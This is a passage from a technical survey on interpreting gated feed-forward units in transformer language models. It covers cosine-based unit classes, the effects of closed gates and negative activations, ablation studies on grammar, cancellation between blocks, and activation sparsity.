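Removing either part brings the activation to zero, so 1.76 correctly measures the effect of removing each part, but not each part's share of the total. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a zero input, has no special rule for products but still splits the activation almost evenly. Attributing the whole activation to the input row leaves out the part that opened the gate, a serious omission if we want to know what triggers the unit.

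Jantsch and colleagues tested different splits. When they scored the words in a prompt, giving 50% to 70% to the branches that carry content, such as the input row, worked best. When they scored individual units and attention heads, giving those branches only about 20% worked best. This result doesn't isolate the gate, because their explanation also involves the queries and keys of the attention layers. They settled on an even split, $\mu = 1/2$, as the most stable compromise, so it remains a convention supported by practical evidence.

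### A definition for each purpose

"Activation" is best reserved for the product, since that is the number that multiplies the output vector, and the gate value should keep its own name. Which number to report depends on the comparison:

| Purpose | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a gate opens | Sign of the gate dot product | The gate row has a definite direction |
| Find the texts that one unit responds to | Unit activation, with the highest and lowest values listed separately | Scale cancels within a unit, and either sign can matter |
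| Compare units in a layer | Length of the contribution | Rescaling a unit doesn't change it |
| Explain one prediction | Unit activation times gradient, checked by removing the unit | It includes the output direction and later layers, but is only a first-order estimate |
| Trace credit to earlier parts | Half through each row | The total is right and neither row is ignored |
| Skip units to save computation | Gate value, or a cheap prediction of the product | The exact product costs too much to compute first |

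## Does a gated unit write back the direction it reads?

A hidden unit adds its output vector to the same residual stream that its two rows read from. In Geva and colleagues' interpretation, the unit writes something new, because its key matches a pattern and its value points to the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. But the output vector can also point along one of the unit's own rows, which strengthens the component that row read, or against it, which removes some of that component.

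For the input row, a short calculation shows the effect. Let $r$ be the residual stream, and suppose normalisation divides it by $s$, so that the unit reads $x = r/s$. Once the unit has added its contribution, the stream's dot product with the input row is

$$u \cdot (r + a v) = (u \cdot r)\left(1 + \frac{\varphi(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot v)}{s}\right)$$

A unit with an open gate therefore multiplies the stream's existing component along the input row. Take $s = 1$ and a gate value of 2. If $u \cdot v = 0.3$, this is a strengthening unit, which turns a dot product of 1 into 1.6 and one of −1 into −1.6. If $u \cdot v = -0.3$, it is a weakening unit, and the results are 0.4 and −0.4. A weakening unit can also reverse the sign if the gate value is large enough. With the same $u \cdot v$, a gate value of 5 would turn 1 into −0.5.

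We can safely compare the cosine between the input row and the output vector across units, because it stays the same if we multiply one vector by a positive constant and divide the other by it, or if we negate both. Negating both flips the sign of the cosine between the gate row and the output vector, so only the absolute value of that second cosine is meaningful by itself.

### Six classes of unit

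Gerstner and Schütze used these two cosines, with a threshold of 0.5, to sort every unit of a model into six classes. The last column gives each class's share of the 352,256 units in OLMo-7B, including variants they count separately as atypical.

| Class | Cosine of output vector with input row | Absolute cosine with gate row | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
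| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

In one enrichment unit, both rows and the output vector are close to "review". At the line break after an e-book's description, where reviews often follow, the unit detects "review" in the residual stream and adds more of it.

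A conditional enrichment unit also adds more of what its input row detects, but its gate row tests for something else. The hypothetical unit that tests for a verb and for "review" would be in this class if its output vector also represented "review". The "well" unit from the double-checking examples is also in this class, although its gate row partly matches "well" too.

The clearest depletion unit concerns "again", and its input row and output vector have a cosine of −0.85. It often activates strongly just before words such as "meanwhile" and "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it removes "again" from the residual stream there, which would keep a similar word out of the prediction. They originally listed the unit's extreme activations as 5.12 and −3.48, while GLUScope shows 3.48 and −5.12 because the two versions use opposite signs for the same unit. This difference doesn't affect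 the cosine.

The "these" unit is a conditional depletion unit even though it promotes "these". Its input row matches residual streams that point away from "these", and the unit cancels part of that direction by adding "these". "Depletion" means weakening a direction in the residual stream, so a depletion unit can still make a token more likely.

In a proportional change unit, the output vector lies along the gate row, and the input row determines how much of it the unit adds or subtracts. One such unit opens its gate when the residual stream points away from "when". Its input row responds to words about time, such as "dates", so the unit promotes "when" if the residual stream points toward those words and suppresses it further if the stream points away from them.

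The "there" unit has an orthogonal output. It reads "here" and "in" and writes "there". Units in this class are closest to the original key-value reading, since most of their output lies in a different direction from the ones they read.

The two unconditional classes are tiny partly for geometric reasons. Most gate rows are nearly orthogonal to their input rows, and if they are exactly orthogonal, then

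$$\cos^2(g, v) + \cos^2(u, v) \le 1$$

An output vector that has a cosine of 0.9 with the input row can then have a cosine of at most 0.44 with the gate row, so the unit is conditional whatever its gate detects. Units whose cosines with the gate row are nearly equal in size can also fall into different classes. The "review" unit counts as enrichment because its cosine is 0.505, and the "these" unit counts as conditional because its cosine is −0.499. Gerstner and Schütze call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and note that conditional units often behave much like unconditional ones.

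### How strict is a threshold of 0.5?

The threshold of 0.5 is very strict compared with chance. In OLMo-7B, the standard deviation for random directions is 0.016, so the threshold is 32 standard deviations from zero. Random vectors would put essentially every unit in the orthogonal output class, but 45% of OLMo-7B's units are outside it.

However, trained vectors can share a few dominant directions, which would raise the cosines between all of them. A fairer comparison would pair each input row with the output vectors of other units in the same layer. If those mismatched pairs had cosines as large as the matched ones, the large cosines would be a property of the whole layer and not evidence of how training pairs a unit's vectors.

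A cosine cutoff of 0.5 is a lenient test of whether a unit copies what it reads. At that cutoff, the output vector is 60 degrees from the row, and only a quarter of its squared length lies along the row. Gerstner and Schütze found almost no units with cosines close to 1 or −1, so even the units in the enrichment classes usually add something new along with the direction they strengthen.

The orthogonal output class has the opposite problem, because it also includes units with cosines of 0.3 or 0.4, far above chance. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted all units by their two cosines, they found no cluster at zero. Many units in this class belong to clusters centred above or below zero, so the class's size overstates how many units leave the directions they read unchanged.

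### Where the classes occur

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of units write along or against a direction they read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these units are conditional enrichment units. Late layers have fewer such units, and those are often proportional change or depletion units.

In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine between input row and output vector is highest in the early-middle layers and falls below zero in the last few, so most units there are weakening units. The share of each unit class varies more between models. In the Yi model, 68% of the units in the first layer are conditional enrichment units. That share then drops almost to zero before rising to around 25% in layers 11 to 17 of 32. OLMo-1B has unusually many conditional depletion units, up to 17% of the units in layer 9 of 16.

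Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, classified units by the sign of the input row's dot product with the output vector, without a threshold. They did this for layers roughly one eighth to five eighths of the way through ten gated models. Strengthening units made up between 53% and 91% of the total, depending on the model, compared with the 50% that random pairing would give.

Gerstner and Schütze explain the depth pattern using the stages of processing proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). In an early stage called feature engineering, the model adds related information to what it has detected. In the last stage, residual sharpening, it removes information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Conditional enrichment units would do the first job and depletion units the second.

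A few units in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fit the first half of this account. One activates on "Egypt" and promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". Another activates on "Massachusetts", and its vectors match both "Massachusetts" and "Boston". But in the late-layer enrichment units that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the output means the same as the input, so those units seem to reinforce an existing prediction. Gerstner and Schütze did not choose the layer 4 examples systematically, however, and the 2025 paper includes no ablations. The evidence for the two stages is mainly that the classes appear at the depths the account predicts.

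### The opposite pattern in GPT-2

An ungated unit has only one key, so there is one cosine to measure. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) studies replications of GPT-2 small and medium, each trained from five random seeds, and some Pythia models. All of these models use GELU. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the GPT-2 units that correspond to depletion are mostly in the earlier layers, while those in gated models are mostly in the later layers. They also cite Voita and colleagues (2024), who found units in the early layers of OPT, a ReLU model, that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. Voita and colleagues didn't compare weights, so these may not be depletion units in the same sense.

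Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure. Their comparison of 12 gated models with GPT-2 can't show that the gate causes the difference, because GPT-2 also differs in its training data and other design choices. GPT-2's age alone is an unlikely explanation, though. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained new GELU models on recent web text, and in the largest, about five units in six wrote against the direction they read.

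Weakening also differs slightly between ungated and gated layers. In an ungated ReLU layer, a weakening unit acts only when its key matches, so it can remove a direction but can't act on the opposite one. In a gated layer, a weakening unit with an open gate shrinks the stream's component along the input row whether that component is positive or negative. The "these" unit relies on the negative case under one of the two possible sign conventions, because its input row then has a negative dot product with the stream on the texts where it promotes "these".

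In both gated and ungated models, units that activate frequently tend to weaken the direction they read. Oh and colleagues summarise earlier results on GPT-2 and Pythia, which are ungated, as showing that most units that activate frequently have an output vector nearly opposed to their key. In OLMo-7B, which is gated, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a unit's input-output cosine and how often its gate is open. The association appears in both designs even though their weakening units are at different depths, and there is no agreed explanation for it.

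### The study of weakening units

In September 2026, Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze followed up the six classes with *Weakening neurons*, which introduced the terms "strengthening" and "weakening". According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, Gerstner and colleagues classify units by thresholds on the cosine. Oh and colleagues report that *Weakening neurons* compares each unit with mismatched pairs. Mismatched pairs are a fairer baseline than random directions.

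The full title attributes "outsize influence" to the weakening units. The main result Dam and Gopalakrishnan cite is that these units have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. When the gate value and $u \cdot v$ are both negative, the bracket in the formula above is greater than 1, so the unit strengthens what it reads, despite its name. At least part of the weakening units' influence therefore comes from such cases.

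All six classes describe what a unit does when its gate is open. A closed gate in a SwiGLU or GEGLU layer reverses the effect, and in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's ten models between 62% and 83% of gates were closed on a typical token. If the correlation found in OLMo-7B holds more widely, the gates of strengthening units are closed even more often than those of other units. A conditional enrichment unit may then strongly enrich a direction on a minority of tokens and slightly reduce it on the rest. The "again" unit switches the other way, reinforcing "again" on words such as "once", where its gate is closed.

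### Why a cosine is not a meaning

A cosine reduces two vectors to one number, but each vector can contain several concepts. Suppose two orthogonal directions represent two concepts, and a unit's input row is $(1, 1)$ and its output vector is $(1, -1)$ along those directions. The cosine is zero, so the unit would be classed as orthogonal output or proportional change. But its input row detects both concepts, and when both dot products are positive, the unit adds to the first concept and subtracts from the second.

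Avrahamy and colleagues found that real output vectors contain separable concepts. They removed one vocabulary channel from an output vector and had the model generate text from what remained. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel from the same vector made them 14% to 24% more frequent, as if the channels had been competing.

The orthogonal output class can be misleading. In layer 29 of OLMo-7B, both rows of one unit respond to "YouTube", and its output vector suppresses "YouTube" while promoting related words such as "views" and "channels". Gerstner and Schütze's rule still classifies the unit as orthogonal output. Another unit in this class has suffixes such as "ian" among the main matches for all three of its vectors, so by its tokens it looks like an enrichment unit.

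A unit can also have a large cosine when it writes a different concept from the one it reads, because related concepts often have similar directions. For example, a unit that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could have a high cosine. We might describe this as either reinforcing the topic or recalling a fact, and the cosine doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing the channels of the input row with those of the output vector could show which concepts the unit strengthens, weakens or adds.

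## What do negative activations and closed gates do?

A gated unit can have a negative activation for two reasons. If its gate is open and the input row's dot product is negative, the activation can be as large in magnitude as a positive one, and the unit subtracts its output vector. The Gemma unit that Avrahamy and colleagues describe promotes "until" in this way. If the gate is closed and the input row's dot product is positive, the activation is also negative, but it is usually small because the gate value is small.

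SiLU is −0.27 at a gate dot product of −1, −0.14 at −3 and −0.015 at −6, so a slightly closed gate passes much more of the input row's dot product than a firmly closed one.

The sign of an activation is partly a convention, unlike whether the gate is open. So the small positive activations that arise when both dot products are negative belong with the small negative ones, since both come from a closed gate.

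Researchers usually interpret a unit by reading the texts with its highest activations, which misses negative activations and closed gates. Those texts nearly always have an open gate and a positive input-row dot product. Adding the texts with the lowest activations covers the large negative activations. Closed-gate activations rarely appear in either list, because open gates produce larger values of both signs. A unit's gate could be closed on 80% of tokens, and we couldn't learn what the unit does on those tokens from the two lists.

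### Separate lists for each combination of signs

GLUScope avoids this problem by sorting tokens by the signs of both dot products before looking for the largest values. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts from the model's training data. For every unit, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the average and the 16 most extreme values of the gate dot product, the gate value, the input-row dot product and the unit activation. The website shows the corresponding texts for a few units, and users can generate pages for others without rerunning the model.

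Their main example is unit 9634 in the last layer, the "again" unit. In GLUScope, its gate row and input row both correspond to "minus again", and its output vector corresponds to "again".

| Gate | Input-row dot product | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Texts with the largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Positive | 15% together with the third row | Adds | No obvious pattern |
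| Open | Negative | 67.7% | Subtracts | Before "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Closed | Positive | 15% together with the first row | Subtracts slightly | No obvious pattern |
| Closed | Negative | 17.34% | Adds slightly | Before "again", as in "once again" |

The last combination is the easiest to interpret. When the residual stream already points towards "again", both dot products are negative, so the gate value is slightly negative and the product is positive. The unit then adds more of "again", often where "again" is the correct next word or a plausible one. The activation in these cases is at most 1.58, while the unit's full range is −5.12 to 3.48, so an ordinary list of top examples would leave these texts out.

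An activation of 1.58 is small only by comparison. The gate value is at most 0.278 in magnitude, so the input row's dot product must be at least 5.6 in magnitude on that token. The input row matches very strongly, with a negative sign, and the gate passes about a quarter of that match.

In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze use the opposite signs for this unit's input row and output vector. There, the unit has weak negative activations on the "once again" texts. Multiplying the "minus again" output vector by a negative activation adds "again", so the effect is the same.

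The earlier paper presents this unit as evidence against treating SiLU and GELU as essentially ReLU, a common assumption in previous work on individual units. With ReLU, the unit would do nothing on the "once again" texts. But this is one unit, and the evidence is a pattern in texts and the direction of the output vector. It doesn't show how much the model's prediction of "again" depends on the unit, or how many other units behave in a readable way when their gates are closed.

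### Removing negative gate values from a few units

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models depend on closed gates by removing the gates' effect from a small group of units in three SwiGLU models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base.

They chose the units by the distribution of their gate dot products. For each unit, they collected $g \cdot x$ over a set of Wikipedia text and rescaled the values to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between these values and a standard normal distribution, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They selected the 1% of units in each layer with the largest distance. These units tend to produce very different dot products for similar inputs, and in models without ReLU their distributions differ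 from a normal distribution mostly in the negative range.

The intervention replaced $g \cdot x$ with $\max(0, g \cdot x)$ in the selected units. This set closed gates to exactly zero, as in a ReGLU layer, and left open gates unchanged.

Kong and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they applied the same change to a random 1% of units. In the second, they applied it to the units closest to a normal distribution, using enough of them to raise perplexity as much as the original intervention did. This took 40% of the units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen3.

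They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs covering many constructions. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only the agreement of verbs with their subjects, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

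| Model | Test | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Matched perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance. The matched control raised perplexity equally but left grammar almost intact, so the drop wasn't just a consequence of a worse model.

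Kong and colleagues also ran eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning. In Llama, average accuracy fell by about 4 points with the selected units and 11 with the matched control. In Mistral, the drops were about 1 and 8 points. These two models show a double dissociation, because intervening on the selected units mainly harms grammar, while the control intervention mainly harms the other abilities. Qwen3 doesn't show this pattern. Its average fell by about 2 points in both cases, and its grammar scores also fell much less.

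The two models' BLiMP scores fell by only 4 to 5 points, so they could still judge most grammatical constructions. Llama's largest losses on BLiMP were in subject–verb agreement and in sentences that leave out a repeated phrase. The early layers mattered most. Changing only Llama's first four layers increased errors on words such as "ever" by 20%.

A closed gate could help with grammar by keeping words distinguishable. Kong and colleagues studied a unit in Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model. They ranked random pairs of tokens by how far apart the unit's dot products were relative to the distance between the inputs. In eight of the top ten pairs, both dot products were negative. For example, the unit separated "for" from "the" by making one much more negative than the other. GELU brings the very negative value close to zero but leaves the other clearly negative, so the unit can still distinguish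 the two words.

This mechanism is less common in Llama. The pairs that its units separate most strongly usually have one positive and one negative dot product, although pairs with two negative dot products are more frequent in the early layers. The intervention also did more harm in layers with more of these double-negative pairs. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because setting negative values to zero removes exactly the difference within those pairs.

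A further experiment reversed the sign of negative gate values but kept their size. With 2% of units altered, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas setting the negative values of 2% of units to zero had only about doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. Reversing a gate value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so we should expect more damage, but hardly this much more. The model's performance evidently depends on these values being negative, not just on their size.

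Their role in the model is less certain. Suppose a unit's gate value is about −0.2 on every token where its gate is closed. On those tokens the unit adds $-0.2\,(u \cdot x)\,v$, a fixed linear function of the input. Later layers would have been trained with this contribution present, so removing it could do a lot of damage even if the gate value carried no information about grammar. To test this, we could set each closed gate to the unit's average over closed-gate tokens, which keeps the steady part and removes only the variation. If grammar still failed, that would indicate that the variation matters. The pairs that differ only in how negative they are suggest that some of the variation does matter.

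### When the weights give the wrong sign

A closed gate reverses a unit's effect, so a strengthening unit could, on average, weaken what it reads. Oh and colleagues measured how often this happens.

They started from the gradient of the unit activation $a(x)$, the local key that varies with the input. Its dot product with the output vector is

$$v \cdot \nabla a(x) = \varphi(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot v) + \varphi'(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,(g \cdot v)$$

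If the dot product of the local key with $v$ is negative, a small push along the local key makes the unit write against the push. The first term of this dot product contains $u \cdot v$, whose sign defines strengthening and weakening, but the gate value multiplies $u \cdot v$. Oh and colleagues averaged the local key over many tokens, including the effect of normalisation, and took its dot product with $v$ to get the unit's effective sign.

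Before comparing signs, they checked that training really matches each unit's output vector to what the unit reads. They kept all the local keys and all the output vectors but shuffled which belonged to which, 999 times. For each arrangement they computed the matrix $J = \sum_i v_i (\nabla a_i)^\top$, which describes how the layer responds to small changes in its input, and scored its symmetry:

$$C(J) = \frac{\langle J, J^\top \rangle}{\lVert J \rVert^2}$$

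where the numerator multiplies matching entries of $J$ and its transpose and adds them up. Units that write along or against their local keys raise this score. In the trained models, including ones with SwiGLU, the real arrangement scored higher than every shuffled one, while at initialisation it fell within their range. Directions that a whole layer shares can't explain this, because a shuffled arrangement has them too, so the model must have learned the match between individual units' vectors.

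In the small and medium ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained, the sign from the weights agreed with the effective sign for 96% to 99% of units. In OLMo-1B, which uses SwiGLU, agreement in the first quarter of the layers fell from 80% after 4 billion training tokens to 17% at the end of training. Over the same period, the share of units in those layers with a negative average gate value rose from 18% to 84%. The disagreement is most extreme in the first layer, where about 0.5% of units write against what they read according to the weights, compared with about 99.5% according to the effective sign.

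To check that closed gates were responsible, Oh and colleagues left out the part of each local key that came from tokens with a closed gate. Agreement returned to 90–92% in every gated model and didn't change in a small GELU model. Leaving out only the closed-gate part along the input row restored most of the lost agreement, while leaving out only the part along the gate row had no effect. This matches the formula, in which the negative gate value multiplies $u \cdot v$ in the first term. A model they trained with ReGLU, which has no negative gate values, had 97% agreement without correction.

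A unit's effective sign is an average, so it can differ from what the unit does when it is most active. Suppose a strengthening unit has a gate value of 3 on 5% of tokens and −0.2 on the rest. Its average gate value is −0.04, so on average it weakens what it reads, even though it has a strong strengthening effect on the tokens that open its gate. Classes based on weights, such as conditional enrichment, still fairly describe the unit's behavior on those tokens, but they can be a poor guide to its effect on ordinary text.

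Closed gates don't fully explain the effective signs. When Oh and colleagues scaled the negative gate values to zero, most units in the middle layers of the gated models still wrote against what they read. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report that the share of such units in OLMo-1B fell from 97% to 63% over the layers they studied.

### How closed gates make neighbouring blocks cancel

If most units in a layer weaken what they read whenever their gates are closed, the small effects can add up. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that they do, while looking for the cause of a known pattern in the residual stream.

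A transformer block consists of an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it. Patrawala and colleagues (2025) found that the vector each block adds to the residual stream tends to point partly opposite to the one the previous block added. In five of seven model families, the average cosine between neighbouring blocks' additions was about −0.2. The researchers suggested, but didn't test, that one block adds candidate features and the next removes the ones that don't fit the context.

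A two-dimensional example shows that closed gates could produce the same pattern without evaluating any features. It has two units with closed gates, each with a gate value of −0.2. One unit's input row and output vector are both $(1,0)$, and the other's are both $(0,1)$.

1. The previous block adds $(3,1)$ to the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation, this raises the input-row dot products of the two units by 3 and 1.
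2. Each gate multiplies the change by −0.2, so the activations change by −0.6 and −0.2.
3. Each unit writes along its own input row, so together they add $(-0.6, -0.2)$, which is −0.2 times the previous block's write.

Neither unit detects anything about the meaning of $(3,1)$, and both would oppose any other vector in the same way. In a real layer, the output vectors only partly align with the input rows, but thousands of closed units cover many directions.

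Dam and Gopalakrishnan call this effect damping. They measured it by removing the previous block's write from the feed-forward layer's input and computing how much more the layer then wrote along the direction of that write. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damping was 0.497 times the length of the write. The layer cancels less than 0.497 of the write, however, because it writes 0.278 along the same direction when the previous write is removed.

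In each of ten gated models, strengthening units with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because strengthening units with open gates amplify the previous write, which offsets part of the damping. Ungated models such as GPT-2 also have damping, but it comes from active units whose output vector opposes their key.

To test the explanation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set all the negative gate values in one feed-forward layer to zero and left its input unchanged. In a second experiment, they continued training the models for 249 million tokens while gradually scaling the negative gate values to zero in every layer. They compared the results with those of a model that had the same extra training but kept its activation function.

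| Experiment | Model | Cosine with negative gate values | Cosine without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer changed | Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.184 | −0.029 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | −0.222 | 0.032 |
| Continued training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.170 | 0.021 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | −0.181 | 0.148 |

These cosines leave out each block's average write and five dimensions of the residual stream that are large on every token.

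In the one-layer experiment, removing negative gate values eliminated the damping almost by definition, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan had already traced most of it to those values. As a control, they dropped open-gate activations at random, which strengthened the cancellation, with cosines of −0.270 and −0.329. The control moved the cosine in the opposite direction, but far enough that the result counted as "not specific" under a rule they had set in advance.

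Continued training is a better test, because it could have rebuilt the damping in the other units but didn't. It made the models worse, by 0.165 nats per token for Qwen and 0.341 for Llama (about 18% and 41% higher perplexity). But a model can get worse without losing the cancellation. Two versions of Qwen that lost about as much performance through changes to their open gates kept cosines of −0.175 and −0.218.

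Models trained from the start without negative gate values give less uniform results. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained four with 60 million parameters and compared them with three ordinary gated models, which had cosines of about −0.03. At the same loss, one of the four still showed cancellation and three didn't. The four needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach that loss, while the ordinary models needed 5.7 billion. In a public pair of models with 1.3 billion parameters, the one with ReGLU was closer to cancelling than the one with SwiGLU, though neither did. So negative gate values cause the cancellation in the released models tested, but a model without them can develop it in another way.

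### Is the damping selective?

Patrawala and colleagues' explanation would still be right if closed gates removed unsuitable features more strongly than suitable ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by replacing the previous block's write with other vectors of the same length and rerunning the next block. In the six models with clear cancellation, damping at the rate of a random direction would have reproduced 55% to 70% of the cancellation. Damping at the rate of random vectors with the same overall distribution as the previous block's writes would have reproduced 88% to 102%. Hardly any of the cancellation therefore depends on what the block wrote for that particular token.

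They also separated the parts of each write that raised the model's loss from the parts that lowered it. In seven models, the next feed-forward layer damped the harmful and helpful parts at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.98 to 1.02. The test could have detected selective removal, since in every model it clearly detected an artificial component that removed a quarter of the strongest harmful parts.

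The result is less clear in the three models with weak but measurable cancellation. If the next block had damped the write only as much as it damps a random direction, only 40% to 50% of the cancellation would have remained. This met a condition that Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set beforehand for rejecting their claim that most of the cancellation is unrelated to the particular write. But in the same three models, the next block damped random vectors resembling the previous block's writes more than it damped the real write. The next block damps the directions that the previous block normally uses, and there is still no sign that it targets the content of a particular write.

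### Does a closed gate mean no retrieval?

In a ReGLU layer, a closed gate means that the unit contributes nothing. For SwiGLU and GEGLU, we can split the memory matrix from the input-row reading by the state of the gates:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \Big(\sum_{\text{open}} \varphi(g_i \cdot x)\, v_i u_i^\top\Big)x + \Big(\sum_{\text{closed}} \varphi(g_i \cdot x)\, v_i u_i^\top\Big)x$$

A closed gate leaves its pair $v_i u_i^\top$ in the matrix with a small negative weight. In the models Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, the second sum contains most of the units for a typical token.

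Whether this counts as retrieval depends on how selective it is. In the key-value reading, a particular input pattern brings up a particular value. The second sum as a whole mostly opposes whatever the previous block wrote, so it is closer to a background process that shrinks part of the residual stream. The "again" unit is closer to retrieval, because its closed-gate activations add a specific word in contexts where that word fits. Kong and colleagues' selected units may be similar, but their experiment can't distinguish information in the gate values from a steady contribution that the model relies on.

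Some of that reliance seems to be adaptation. Removing the negative gate values of 2% of the units, without retraining, doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed all negative gate values from Llama-3.2-1B during continued training, perplexity rose by only about 41%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that a trained model can replace much of what its closed gates do.

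Treating a closed gate as inactive is often a reasonable approximation for a single unit on a single token, especially if the gate dot product is well below −3. The approximation fails when the input row matches very strongly. It also fails for a whole layer, because thousands of small contributions point in related directions. If a feature in the residual stream shrinks in the next block, that doesn't show that the block suppresses that feature specifically. Dam and Gopalakrishnan expect the next gated layer to write against the feature on average anyway, so the useful comparison is with how much a random direction shrinks in the same place.

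## How sparse are the activations of gated layers?

The key-value reading explains a layer's output as a sum of retrieved values, so it is most useful when each token retrieves only a few of them. We can examine each unit when 50 are active, but with 10,000 the sum explains little, even though it is still correct. In Geva and colleagues' ReLU model, a typical token retrieved about 400 to 2,000 values per layer. A SwiGLU layer has no clear division between active and inactive units, because its closed gates still let a little through.

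### Three measures of sparsity

Sparsity is the share of inactive units, but papers use different tests for "inactive":

- **Exact zeros.** The unit adds nothing at all. This measure needs no threshold, but SiLU and GELU almost never produce an exact zero.
- **Near-zeros.** The activation is smaller than some threshold. The result depends on the threshold and on each unit's arbitrary scale.
- **Removable units.** We set the smallest activations to zero and check how much worse the model becomes. The result depends on the test and on how much damage we accept.

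If a layer's activations are 4, −2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0, then 20% are exactly zero and 60% have an absolute value below 0.5. We can't tell from these values what share could be removed without much effect on the model's output, because that depends on what the later layers do with this layer's output.

### Gated and ungated units in one model

Ge trained mixture-of-experts models in which each expert has a SwiGLU part and an ungated squared-ReLU part. Both parts read the same input, and the expert adds their outputs. Each part gets half of the expert's parameters, but the squared-ReLU part has more units because each of its units needs two weight vectors instead of three. In the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, each expert has 288 SwiGLU units and 432 squared-ReLU units.

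On 5.4 million tokens of held-out text, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero. About 660 of the 56 billion SwiGLU activations were exactly zero, or about 0.000001%. On a typical token, an expert therefore uses about 62 of its 432 ungated units and all 288 of its gated units.

Gated units look much sparser by the removal test. Ge used a separate model of the same size, with 576 SwiGLU units per expert and no ungated ones. For each token, Ge kept only the activations with the largest absolute values in each expert.

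| Units removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.970 |
| 20% | 0.0001 | 13.971 |
| 40% | 0.0013 | 13.988 |
| 50% | 0.0036 | 14.020 |
| 70% | 0.0247 | 14.319 |
| 80% | 0.0687 | 14.963 |

Before any units were removed, the SwiGLU model's loss was 0.0087 nats higher than the mixed model's. Removing half of the SwiGLU model's units raised its loss by less than half of that difference, but removing 80% raised it by about eight times the difference. Skipping the mixed model's zero activations does not raise its loss.

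These percentages also depend on which units we count. Each token uses only four of the 69 experts in a layer, so the router excludes 94% of the layer's units before any pruning. The SwiGLU model with half of the remaining units removed therefore uses about 3% of all the units in the layer.

### How many units can released models lose?

Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many units could be removed from released Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each token, they kept just enough of a vector's largest entries by absolute value to reach a fraction $p$ of the sum of all its absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They tried a range of values of $p$ and defined critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table shows critical sparsity in percent, averaged over nine tests.

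| Model | Layer input | Gate value | Input-row dot product | Unit activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 29 | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51 | 53 | 42 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28 | 27 | 29 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 28 | 31 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42 | 17 | 29 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54 | 40 | 52 | 66 |

The layer-input column counts coordinates of the layer's input vector, so it doesn't measure how many memories the layer uses. The other three columns count hidden units but rank them differently, and in every model we can remove the most units when we rank them by the product.

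Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units per layer, so removing 52% still leaves about 6,900 values per layer for each token, several times as many as in Geva and colleagues' model. Explaining a single decision can take far fewer. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 200 units for subject–verb agreement.

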